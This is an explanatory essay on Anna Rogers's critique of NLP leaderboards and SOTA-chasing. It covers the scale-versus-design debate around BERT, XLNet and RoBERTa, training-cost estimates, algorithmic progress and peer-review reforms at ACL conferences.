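# Anna Rogers on NLP leaderboards and the pursuit of state-of-the-art scores

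## What did Rogers say was wrong with leaderboards in 2019?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to read, translate and write human language. Researchers compare these programs, called models, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on a benchmark, and the best result so far is called the state of the art, or SOTA. On 30 June 2019, Anna Rogers argued in a blog post, "How the Transformers broke NLP leaderboards", that these rankings had come to leave out most of what researchers need to interpret them.

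Rogers works on NLP and was a researcher at the University of Massachusetts in 2019. She has since moved to the IT University of Copenhagen, the affiliation she gave in *Mind your Language (Model)* (Luccioni and Rogers, 2023), a position paper on what researchers in her field assume about large language models.

### GLUE and the models that climbed it

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, was one of the most widely used benchmarks of the time. *On the comparability of pre-trained language models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) describes it as a set of nine datasets. Two involve single sentences, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. The other seven involve pairs of sentences, with tasks such as judging whether two questions ask the same thing, whether one statement follows from another, or how close two sentences are in meaning.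 The leaderboard ranks models by their average score across the datasets. The organisers provide training examples with answers but keep the test answers private.

Most of the models that climbed this ranking learned in two stages. The first and more expensive stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of general text through a task that needs no human labeling, such as predicting the next word or filling in blanked-out words. The second is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on the benchmark's own examples. The Transformers in Rogers's title are models with a neural network design from 2017 that takes in a whole sequence of words at once. GPT, BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet are all Transformers.

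Leaderboard scores rose very quickly. Aßenmacher and Heumann report a score of 70.0 for the best entry built on ELMo, an early pretrained model that was not a Transformer, 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, and 80.5 for the larger version of Google's BERT, released in late 2018. According to *Natural Language Processing Models Get Literate*, a review of the year from DeepLearning.AI, BERT did so well that GLUE's organisers began to compare the models' scores with human scores, and in June 2019 a Microsoft derivative of BERT called MT-DNN beat the human scores.

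That same month, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Google released XLNet, which beat BERT on 20 tasks and set a new state of the art on 18. "The king is dead. Long live the king," wrote the NLP researcher Sebastian Ruder, in a reaction collected by TOPBOTS, a commercial site that summarises AI research. Rogers's post came out within days of XLNet. On Twitter she described it as a summary of several discussions among researchers about huge models, so the complaint wasn't hers alone. The people she credited included Yoav Goldberg and one of the GLUE benchmark's creators, Samuel Bowman.

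### Why the ranking stopped being informative

A researcher who looks at a leaderboard usually wants advice about design. If model A sits above model B, perhaps A's way of learning is the better one and worth building on. But a score depends on at least three things, which one can write as

score = f(design, data, compute),

where compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training. If two entries had the same data and the same compute, a gap between their scores is evidence about design (or luck). If all three differ, the gap could come from any of them, and one number per model is not enough to say which.

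Rogers's main objection was that leaderboards rank models entirely by task score and ignore the data, compute and training time behind it, according to *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP*, a blog essay that discusses her post. GLUE's organisers, for example, had fixed the training examples that came with the benchmark, but not the text a model could be trained on beforehand.

The figures Aßenmacher and Heumann collected show how widely the entries differed. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The compute column is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a full day at a thousand trillion operations a second.

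| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Compute | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 117 million | under 13 GB | 0.96 | 72.8 |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 13 GB | 0.96 or 2.24 | 78.3 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 13 GB | 3.84 or 8.96 | 80.5 |
| XLNet-Large | 340 million | 126 GB | 44.8 | 88.4 |

The models in the last two rows, BERT and XLNet, are the same size. XLNet's new idea was to learn to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders, whereas BERT fills in blanks. But XLNet was also trained on nearly ten times as much text and used between five and twelve times as much compute. (BERT's compute has two values because Aßenmacher and Heumann could not determine which generation of Google's processors its makers had used.) Someone who sees only the scores, 80.5 and 88.4, can't tell how much of the 7.9-point difference came from the new idea.

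XLNet's leaderboard entry was an ensemble, meaning that its makers trained several models and combined their answers. When Aßenmacher and Heumann compared single models on GLUE's development questions, a practice set with public answers, the gap between BERT-Large and XLNet shrank from 7.9 points to 3.4. Ensembling probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the second comparison leaves out one of the nine tasks. But a good part of XLNet's lead seems to have had nothing to do with how it learns.

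Even the amount of training data was hard to determine. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) estimates it for the leading models and puts XLNet at 78 GB, or around 13 billion words, well below the 126 GB in the table. The upward trend is clear on any count. By the paper's estimates, BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words in October 2018, and T5, a Google model of October 2019, on about 130 billion. The leaderboards did not show this fortyfold increase in a year.

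Rogers summed this up in the slogan "more data & compute = SOTA is NOT research news". The higher score can be real, and the model useful, even if other researchers learn little from it. If a laboratory trains a familiar design on ten times as much text and gets a better result, they learn that more text helps, which they had good reason to expect. A method that achieved the same improvement without more text would give them something to build on.

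Nobody could tell from the ranking whether the record scores of 2019 came mostly from scale. That is enough for the case against leaderboards, whatever the answer is. Finding the answer would require experiments that vary design and scale separately.

TOPBOTS contrasts Rogers's slogan with the view of Ruder, who thought that big models help researchers see the fundamental limits of the current approach. That seems a fair reason to build them, but it is a weaker reason to rank designs by their scores, because a model can expose those limits whatever its rank on the leaderboard.

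In September 2019 Rogers made the point again in a *WIRED* article, "Artificial Intelligence Confronts a 'Reproducibility' Crisis". The article described how hard it had become for researchers to repeat one another's experiments, partly because the experiments needed so much hardware. "Is that even research anymore?" Rogers asked. She said it was unclear whether a team was showing "the superiority of your model or your budget".

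### What XLNet cost to train

The size of the budget was itself a matter of dispute. XLNet's paper states that the team trained the large version on 512 TPU v3 chips for about two and a half days. TPUs are processors that Google designs for neural networks and rents out by the hour. Elliot Turner, an AI entrepreneur, took the rental price of $8 an hour and announced on Twitter that XLNet had cost $245,000:

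512 chips × 60 hours × $8 = $245,760.

The sum is correct but the units are wrong, as Synced's *The Staggering Cost of Training SOTA AI Models* (2019) explained a few days later. The $8 paid for an hour on a Cloud TPU device, and one device holds four chips. XLNet therefore needed 128 devices:

128 devices × 60 hours × $8 = $61,440.

James Bradbury, a researcher at Google, arrived at the same figure. He added that the XLNet paper might have meant cores, of which each device has eight, in which case the cost would be $30,720.

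The middle figure is correct if the XLNet paper is read literally, and two other numbers in Synced's article support the conversion. Google's BERT paper equates 16 Cloud TPUs with 64 chips, or four chips per device. The going rate for 256 TPU v3 cores was $256 an hour, or a dollar per core, which agrees with $8 for an eight-core device. Aßenmacher and Heumann also count XLNet's hardware as 128 devices, but this adds little support because they presumably relied on the same sentence in the XLNet paper. *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* was still repeating the mistaken figure when it put the cost at around $250,000.

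An outsider could easily miscalculate the cost of training a model, because chips, cores and devices differ by factors of two, four and eight, and papers used different units. Prices also varied. The developers of Grover, another large model from 2019, reported paying $0.30 per core-hour. At that rate, training XLNet on 1,024 cores would have cost $18,432. Synced noted that Google was unlikely to charge its own researchers the full price.

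Some laboratories published even less. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 gave no information about training resources, and outside estimates differed. Synced repeated a press report of 256 cores. Aßenmacher and Heumann, relying on an earlier estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues, listed eight devices, or 64 cores.

Each of these sums also covers only one successful training run. They leave out failed attempts and trial runs to find good settings, which Aßenmacher and Heumann argue papers should report as well. So $61,440 is best read as the list price of XLNet's final run. Google probably paid less, and the whole project surely used more computing than that run did.

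### Who could not compete

The corrected figure is less dramatic, but Rogers's argument still holds. At $61,440, XLNet cost nearly nine times as much to train as BERT-Large, which Synced estimated at $6,912. Any group that wanted to show that its own design beat XLNet's on the leaderboard had to spend a similar amount, without knowing whether the result would be worth it.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) cites Rogers's post for the point that rankings that ignore cost do the most harm to people with few resources, such as independent researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told Synced that some models were too big to run even at MILA, his institute in Montreal and one of the field's leading academic centres.

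Ethayarajh and Jurafsky restate the problem in economic terms. A model's users benefit from any improvement in accuracy, but are worse off when the model gets larger or more expensive to run. On a leaderboard, an improvement counts only if it moves the model past a rival, and size and running cost don't count at all. They imagine a task on which a very simple model gets 78%, a somewhat better one 81% and a BERT-based one 92%. A small, cheap model with 85% might suit many people, but it would not take first place, so researchers have little reason to build it.

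Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are careful not to overstate this. Some researchers built efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and, by its makers' measure, keeps 97% of the original's language understanding. Small groups could not afford to compete for the top of the leaderboard, but they could still do some pretraining. Google suggested that they could pretrain BERT-Base on a single rented device in about two weeks for around $500.

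### What to do about it

One remedy is to publish what models cost. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take this idea from data statements, the descriptions that some researchers publish with their datasets, and cite Rogers's post for its likely benefits. One is that poorer groups could compete more equally with large institutions, since a group that cannot win on accuracy could compete on efficiency. They also name Rogers among those who expected more interest in cheap models if a low cost improved a model's standing.

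There are several ways to do this. In the discussion around the post, a commenter named Rohit Pgarg proposed a chart with accuracy on one axis and compute on the other. *Current Issues with Transfer Learning in NLP* would add a third axis for the amount of training data, but concedes that such a chart no longer yields an overall winner. If one model is more accurate and another uses less compute, the chart can't show which is better. It can only rule out a model that another beats on every axis.

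Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for training time, model size, speed and energy use, and to let each visitor weight these and re-rank the models, even if that means there is no single winner. They want leaderboards to impose this requirement because authors have little incentive to volunteer the figures, and because teams often submit a model to a leaderboard before they submit the paper to a conference. There were partial precedents. The leaderboard for SNLI, a benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another, already displayed model size without counting it towards the rank, and a 2020 contest called EfficientQA limited model size.

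Published resource figures would show readers that two models used different resources, but not which model has the better design, which was the original question. Comparing designs would require pretraining the models on the same text, and Aßenmacher and Heumann ask why the field had no standard corpus for this. One obstacle was that BooksCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books on which GPT, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were all partly pretrained, was no longer publicly available by 2020.

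## Did the record scores come from scale or from better ideas?

One way to find out is to train XLNet on the same text as BERT and compare the two models again. Yang, Dai and colleagues, who built XLNet, did this. The first version of their paper made the comparison only for a smaller model, as Saravia notes in *XLNet Outperforms BERT on Several NLP Tasks*. The revised version, *XLNet* (2019), made it for the full-size model.

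### XLNet on BERT's text

In the full-size comparison, BERT-Large and XLNet learned from the same 13 GB of books and Wikipedia articles, with nearly the same training settings. On SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark where a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage or recognise that the passage doesn't contain one, BERT-Large scored 81.8. XLNet scored 87.8 when trained on BERT's text and 88.8 when trained on its full 126 GB, so it kept six points of its seven-point lead without the extra text. On MNLI, the GLUE dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, the three scores were 86.6, 88.4 and 89.8, so XLNet kept 1.8 points of its 3.2-point lead.

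That lead is larger than Rogers's slogan suggests, but the original BERT was a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues also tested two modified versions, one that blanked out whole words instead of fragments and one that dropped a secondary training task, predicting whether two passages belonged together. Against the best of the three BERTs, with the same training text, XLNet's lead falls from 1.8 points to 1.1 on MNLI and from 6.0 to 2.3 on SQuAD 2.0, so small changes to BERT closed more than half of the SQuAD gap.

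XLNet also combined more than one idea. Besides predicting words in many orders, it used the network of an earlier model, Transformer-XL, which can reuse what it computed for the previous stretch of text. Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the two with an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component at a time. At the smaller model size, BERT scored 76.3 on SQuAD 2.0, Transformer-XL trained with BERT's fill-in-the-blank exercise scored 79.6, and XLNet scored 81.3. About two thirds of the gain was therefore present before the new prediction method was added. On MNLI, the total gain was smaller, and the new method accounted for most of it.

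### RoBERTa: the old design with more training

Within a month of Rogers's post, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and the University of Washington ran the opposite experiment in *RoBERTa*. They kept BERT's network and its fill-in-the-blank exercise but changed the rest of the training. They dropped the exercise with pairs of passages, chose new blanks each time the model processed a text, and used only full-length passages. They raised the batch size, the number of passages a model processes between parameter updates, from 256 to about 8,000. They then trained on more text and for longer.

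The table gives their results next to BERT's and XLNet's. The third column is the number of passages each model processed in training, as a multiple of BERT's, which follows from the batch sizes and step counts that Liu and colleagues list. (The 13 GB and 16 GB collections are the same books and articles after different cleaning.)

| Model | Text | Passages processed | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
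| BERT-Large | 13 GB | 1× | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| XLNet, BERT's text | 13 GB | 1× | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| XLNet, all text | 126 GB | 4× | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's text | 16 GB | 3.2× | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 3.2× | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 160 GB | 9.6× | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| RoBERTa, longest training | 160 GB | 16× | 90.2 | 89.4 |

RoBERTa scored 88.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, compared with XLNet's 88.4, without using XLNet's idea. Liu and colleagues wrote that this raised questions about how much design matters compared with "more mundane details like dataset size and training time".

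The rows support the "compute" half of "more data & compute" better than the "data" half, though. Ten times as much text, with the same amount of training, added only 0.3 points on MNLI and 0.4 on SQuAD 2.0. Five times as much training then added 0.9 and 1.7 points. The largest gains, 2.4 and 5.5 points, came when the team switched to its own training recipe, before it added any text.

Besides changing the recipe, this version of RoBERTa processed more than three times as many passages as BERT, and the extra training probably explains a good part of that jump. When Liu and colleagues tested the new blanks, the removal of the passage exercise and the larger batches separately on small models, each moved the scores by a point or less. Careful tuning probably explains a good part of the jump too. The team's own small BERT, trained with the original method of choosing blanks, scored 78.3 on SQuAD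 2.0, against 76.3 for the published model. That two-point gap between nearly identical models is about as large as many of the leads that put a new design on top of a leaderboard.

RoBERTa also needed four times as many passages as XLNet had processed in June, so it didn't show that BERT's design was equally good with the same amount of training. Liu and colleagues concede in a footnote that more tuning might improve the rival methods too, and XLNet did improve. Yang and colleagues retrained it with RoBERTa's settings on 158 GB of text, which took five and a half days instead of two and a half. The new XLNet beat RoBERTa by 0.6 points on MNLI, 1.2 on SQuAD 2.0 and 2.2 on RACE, a set of English exam questions, though it lost slightly on two of the smaller GLUE tasks. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison of the two designs at large scale, and XLNet's idea seems to have added about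 a point. Retraining added more, raising XLNet's own SQuAD 2.0 score by 1.8 points.

By then XLNet's developers were applying a standard much like Rogers's. They excluded ALBERT, another new model, from the comparison because its wider layers needed much more compute, which made it hard to draw scientific conclusions.

### Can anyone separate the causes?

Aßenmacher and Heumann reviewed these experiments in 2020 and concluded that nobody could completely separate the effects of design, text and compute. They would not say which mattered most, but thought that larger pretraining resources explained a substantial part of the recent gains.

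They also objected that most matched comparisons took place at BERT's scale, because BERT was the reference point. A design that wins with 13 GB of text may not win with ten times as much. They proposed that researchers stop writing just "architecture A is superior to architecture B" and also state the task, the amount and kind of pretraining text, and the length of pretraining.

Scale helps some tasks much more than others. ULMFiT, a non-Transformer model from 2018, had 33 million parameters and was pretrained on 0.18 GB of text. BERT-Large had ten times the parameters and 72 times the text. On four benchmarks for classifying reviews or articles, Aßenmacher and Heumann list BERT-Large's advantage as between 0.09 and 0.66 points. ULMFiT already scored above 95% on three of the four, so scale could improve little.

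Rogers was largely right about the jump from BERT to the record scores of 2019, but "more data & compute" leaves out the training recipe, and XLNet's new method did contribute something. The experiments comparing BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa don't measure how much two earlier ideas, the Transformer and pretraining, contributed, because all three models build on both.

### If scale works, is that a discovery?

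Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". He published it in March 2019, a few months before Rogers's post. Over decades of AI research, Sutton saw researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helped for a while, until a more general method with much more computation overtook it. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human ideas of good play, and the same happened in Go.

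Anyone who accepts this should find RoBERTa more instructive than XLNet. It showed that an existing design could still improve a lot, and that researchers might do better to train it properly than to invent another. They did not know how much more text and compute would help, or for how long the gains would continue, even if, as Rogers could reply, everyone expected some improvement. Researchers need those numbers to decide where to direct their effort.

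Ruder defended big models on the grounds that they expose the limits of the current approach. His newsletter *Bigger vs. smaller models, powerful vs. dumb models* (2019) gives the example of GPT-2 8B, a version of GPT-2 that researchers at NVIDIA had trained with 8.3 billion parameters, 24 times as many as BERT. It was slightly better than GPT-2 at predicting Wikipedia text but worse on LAMBADA, another test of word prediction. Ruder concluded that simply scaling up did not directly bring significant improvements on other tasks. Later models were much larger and kept improving, so the result did not show a limit, though it may have seemed to. Still, only a team with a very large model could have run the test.

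This is a good argument for experiments on scale, but a much weaker one for leaderboards. Learning how performance depends on scale requires results at several scales with the design held fixed, as in the RoBERTa rows of the table. A leaderboard entry gives a result at only one scale and usually doesn't report what that scale was. RoBERTa broke records with more data and compute, which would make it "NOT research news" if the slogan were read literally, but it was news because its makers reported the intermediate results.

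Ehud Reiter argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* (2026) that a failure shared by several obsolete language models may still point to a fundamental limitation of the technology.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Since 2019 researchers have tried to measure the contribution of better methods across the whole field. They call it algorithmic progress: improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Measuring it requires a common scale, because few models from different years have taken the same tests, and old tests become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

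score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a number for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, so two models can be compared through the benchmarks that link them even if they have none in common.

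Once capability is measured on one scale, we can compare how much training compute it took to reach a given level in different years. If one model needed 10²⁵ operations and another reached the same level a year later with a sixth of that, efficiency rose sixfold, which is roughly the yearly rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the field. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, the research group where several of them work, was slower. Colin Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, gives it as a halving of the required compute about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Over three years, the first rate compounds to a factor of 216 and the second to about 23. Both rates mean that better methods matter a great deal, but the size of the effect is far from settled.

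Such a calculation measures algorithmic progress as a residual, meaning any improvement in performance that did not come from training compute. The residual includes gains from better text as well as from better network design. If a laboratory removes junk web pages or pays experts to write worked solutions, its next model may reach the old score with less compute, and the reduction counts as algorithmic progress. The estimates therefore separate compute from design and data combined, whereas Rogers had grouped data with compute.

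The contributions of scale and ideas can't be cleanly separated, because the gain from an idea can depend on the scale at which it is used. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers: the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and reduce the compute needed by a factor of four at 10²⁵.

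The most direct statement from a leading laboratory comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A model just under that mark would still have used about 26,000 times as much compute as XLNet did in 2019, which took about 4 × 10²¹ operations (44.8 petaflop/s-days).

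Part of the recent progress came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. Kaplan's article compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage lists some of the figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. So o1 gained more over GPT-4o from reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5 did from better pretraining.

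Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so not all of this progress came from better ideas. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the capability of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The proposed explanation is that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, the acceleration required both a new method and the hardware to apply it at scale.

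These findings suggest that Rogers's claim is outdated more than that it was wrong. Methods can improve on average across many models even if a particular record in 2019 came mostly from longer training. But "more data & compute" now leaves out too much to describe the newest models. Luccioni and Rogers had moved in this direction by 2023, when they listed the claim that performance is predominantly due to scale among those that researchers should re-examine. The slogan's other half, about research news, has held up better. XLNet's makers published their method and RoBERTa's makers released their code, but companies now keep many of their best training methods secret, so a higher score that comes from a new idea may teach other researchers no more than one that comes from a bigger budget.

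### Rogers's answer to the bitter lesson

Rogers addressed Sutton's argument directly in a 2026 essay, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, in the blog-post track of the ICLR machine learning conference. She doubts that many NLP researchers believe scale is all you need. She instead questions a milder reading of Sutton, that methods relying on human knowledge lose to methods relying on computation. She thinks language models may be a counterexample to this claim, though they seem to be the perfect example of it.

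Her reason is that language models get their data differently from chess and Go programs. A game-playing program can generate unlimited games, select which positions to learn from, and treat every result as equally reliable. Text has to be written by people, so developers must take what exists, and its quality depends on why the author wrote it. Sutton warned researchers against building in their own knowledge, but his warning doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data. According to Rogers, scaling made language models more dependent on human knowledge and gave researchers less control over it.

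The 160 GB of text used to train RoBERTa reflected human judgment about which data to add, some of it aimed at a type of test question, though Rogers does not use this example. One part, OpenWebText, consists of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so thousands of unpaid users had already screened them for quality. Another part, Stories, is web text filtered to resemble Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which make up one of GLUE's nine datasets. Rogers describes a recent practice of choosing pretraining text to improve results on selected benchmarks, and compares it to the old habit of writing rules by hand.

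Sutton partly agrees with Rogers. In a podcast interview that she quotes, he called it an open question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also "lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them once the supply of text runs out.

The obvious objection is synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training. Rogers answers that the generating model itself learned from people. This answer is convincing when the model only rephrases what it has read, although a clearer version of a known fact may still be easier to learn from. It is less convincing when a computer can check the output. If a model writes a thousand attempts at a program and a computer keeps those that pass the tests, the remaining programs can contain solutions that no human wrote. The same is true of proofs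 in a formal language. In both cases the information comes from the checker, and running it again takes only compute.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore restores a good part of the analogy that Rogers rejects. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 suggests how much a second stage of training can improve a model without making it better at predicting human text. The process still depends on people, however. Unlike a chess program, which can start from random moves, o1 started from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. People also design many of the tasks and graders, and Rogers cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the view that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

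Rogers limits her claim in a way that fits this evidence. She says models unavoidably depend on people where human knowledge is a large part of what they have to capture, as opposed to "only world physics or abstract logic". Mathematics and much of programming fall largely outside her claim, and there computation can produce new training material. But a program cannot learn what a new law says, how a dialect is changing or what patients in a particular clinic worry about by checking its own answers. Someone has to find out and write it down, which is why Rogers wants the field to reward people who contribute good data as well as those who build models.

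## Should a paper be rejected because it does not beat the best score?

Researchers in NLP earn recognition mainly through papers at selective conferences, where a few reviewers judge whether a dataset, an analysis or a more efficient model counts as a contribution. On 3 April 2020 Rogers published another blog post, "Peer review in NLP: Reject-if-not-SOTA", about reviewers who reject papers for missing the top score. It opens with a researcher's tweet about a three-line review from EMNLP 2019. The reviewer's main criticism was that the paper's results did not beat the state of the art. Rogers blamed such reviews on tired and underpaid reviewers, the large number of papers and the glorification of benchmarks.

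### Why reviewers look at the score

Later that year she developed the argument with Isabelle Augenstein, a colleague in Copenhagen. *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (Rogers and Augenstein, 2020) traces the habit to the task that conferences set. Organisers want to rank all submissions by merit and accept roughly the top quarter, but most papers near that boundary are about equally good. Rogers and Augenstein borrow the hypothesis that merit follows a Zipf distribution, in which the paper ranked k has merit proportional to 1/k. Under that hypothesis, if a conference accepts 200 papers, the last one it accepts is only 0.5% better than the first it rejects (1/200 against 1/201).

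The papers also differ in kind, so a reviewer may have to weigh a careful evaluation against a more original model, or either against a new dataset. In 2006 the organisers of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, assigned up to nine additional reviewers to disputed papers. Those who had to discuss the difficult cases were reportedly "nearly driven insane".

Most reviewers are unpaid, get little credit and have a few hours for each paper. People in that position tend to replace a hard question with an easier one, an idea Rogers and Augenstein take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Deciding how good a paper is requires judgment, but anyone can quickly check whether its score beats the previous record. Rogers and Augenstein list other shortcuts, such as marking papers down for clumsy English, an unfashionable topic or a simple method. Comparing scores is probably the easiest shortcut,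 because authors print their score in a table next to their rivals' scores.

### What a reviewer misses

Suppose the record on some benchmark is 90.0. Paper A reports 90.6 after training the leading model on five times as much text. Paper B presents a new training method that gets 89.2 with a tenth of the record holder's compute, and an ablation that identifies which part of the method is responsible. A reviewer who insists on a record would accept A and reject B. But by the reasoning of Rogers's 2019 post, B is more useful because other researchers can build on its method. A's lead might also disappear in a second training run, since two nearly identical small BERTs differed by two points in the RoBERTa experiments.

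So a top score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a contribution, since A has one but adds little and B adds something without one.

Rogers and Augenstein accept that a new method in an engineering paper should be significantly better than its predecessors in some respect, such as its need for data or compute, how easily people can interpret it, or how plausible it is as a model of human thinking. B meets this standard. A method fails it if it is less accurate, needs at least as much data and compute, and is no easier to understand, although an unexpected failure may still be worth publishing as a negative result.

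The demand for records also penalises authors for bad timing. If another team raises the record while B's authors are writing up, reviewers can reject the paper for a result that would have been publishable a few months earlier. Rogers and Augenstein call this a hamster wheel, in which experiments are already outdated when authors submit them.

Authors adapt to the reviewers they expect. LMU's *Comment 265*, an anonymous complaint collected for a panel at the ACL 2022 conference, recommends using the latest neural models and reporting state-of-the-art results to get a paper accepted. This is one disgruntled opinion, but the advice is rational if reviewers behave as Rogers describes. The result is SOTA-chasing, where a paper's main contribution is a higher score and little else in it has lasting value.

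Much of the harm from requiring the best score is that people take their work elsewhere or never do it. Linguists and lexicographers have less reason to attend a conference where reviewers tell them that BERT has made WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, irrelevant. Organisers of a shared test could use it to learn which kinds of method suit which kinds of question, but a contest for first place draws attention to the winner instead. Record scores also create false expectations. Researchers announced superhuman results in translation and speech recognition while captions on video calls were still full of mistakes.

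### The case for the score

A reviewer who ignores the score has to rely on judgment, and reviewers' judgments are very inconsistent. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, gave a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, the popular version of Rogers and Augenstein's paper in The Gradient, reports that the committees disagreed on 57% of accepted papers, so a second review would have reversed more than half of the acceptances. (The research paper gives 57% as the share of all papers, which can't be right, because two committees that each accept a quarter can disagree on at most half.) A second committee that chose a quarter of the papers at random would have rejected 75% of the first committee's choices, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not much better.

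A score also doesn't depend on the author's reputation. Rogers and Augenstein mention an experiment from 1982 in which two psychologists resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had published them, with the authors' names replaced by unknown ones. Reviewers rejected many of them for flawed methods. A student at an obscure university who holds the record on a benchmark at least has evidence that a snobbish reviewer can't easily dismiss.

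Measurement has also protected the field from hype. US government agencies funded language technology almost continuously for three decades from the mid-1980s, partly because Charles Wayne, an official who ran many of the programmes, insisted on shared tests that let funders see progress. Those tests served the funders' long-term goals. In 2020, by contrast, a student looking for a project was more likely to pick a benchmark from a website listing current records, with the next conference deadline in mind.

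These are good reasons to have scores, but they don't justify the rule. Two reviewers will always agree that 89.2 is less than 90.0, but in the example they would agree on the wrong decision, because the score measures something narrower than whether the paper should be accepted. The score is also only partly fair, since it ignores the authors' reputation but favors those with bigger budgets. It should decide the matter when a paper claims to have the best system, because it tests that claim. Otherwise, failing to beat the best score is not a reason to reject a paper.

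### From advice to policy

Conference organisers accepted this argument almost at once, at least on paper. EMNLP's organisers published advice to reviewers on 17 May 2020, about six weeks after Rogers's post. As quoted in *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020), they told reviewers not to reject papers just for falling short of the state of the art, and suggested asking "state of which art?" instead. ACL's *Reviewing Advice* for its 2021 conference repeated the text, along with a warning not to accept papers just because their results were better. (ACL, the Association for Computational Linguistics, runs both conferences.)

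Rogers and Augenstein doubted that "naming and shaming" shortcuts would be enough. They wanted conferences to match papers with suitable reviewers, use different forms and acceptance quotas for different kinds of paper, announce their priorities in advance, and stop asking for an overall score. The paper's anonymous reviewers were disappointed that these proposals were not new. Rogers and Augenstein agreed, but replied that the field had enough ideas and was not implementing them. EMNLP accepted the paper for Findings, a new second-tier publication that the paper criticises.

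Rogers put some of these ideas into practice as a program chair of ACL 2023, which received a record 4,864 submissions. According to *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023), the chairs' tutorial for reviewers listed 14 shortcuts to avoid, including "reject if not SOTA". Authors stated what kind of contribution they were making, such as an engineering experiment, a more efficient method or a reproduction of earlier work, and the chairs looked for reviewers who had expressed interest in that kind. Reviewers gave separate scores for how sound and how exciting they found the paper, instead of an overall recommendation. Authors could also report a bad review to the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers.

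Authors reported 12.9% of the 12,606 reviews, sometimes for several reasons.

| Complaint | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA" | 5.38% |
| Reviewer lacks expertise | 4.30% |
| Scores don't match the text | 3.55% |
| Not specific enough | 2.16% |
| Rude or unprofessional | 1.69% |
| Missing or too short | 1.63% |
| Doesn't fit the type of contribution | 1.21% |

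Shortcuts were the most common complaint, but the form grouped demands for SOTA with several others, so the data show only that authors reported such demands in at most 5.38% of reviews. The true rate could be higher, because some authors don't complain, or lower, because authors complain mostly about negative reviews and area chairs found many complaints not fully justified.

Efficiency papers did about as well as other papers, whereas they should have done badly if reviewers had still been rejecting everything short of a record. Counting Findings, the conference accepted 50.3% of papers whose authors named efficiency as a contribution, compared with 46.9% of all papers and 46.7% of engineering experiments. The efficiency advantage is small enough to be chance. The conference also accepted 66% of reproduction studies, though there were only about 80 of them, and 57% of theory papers.

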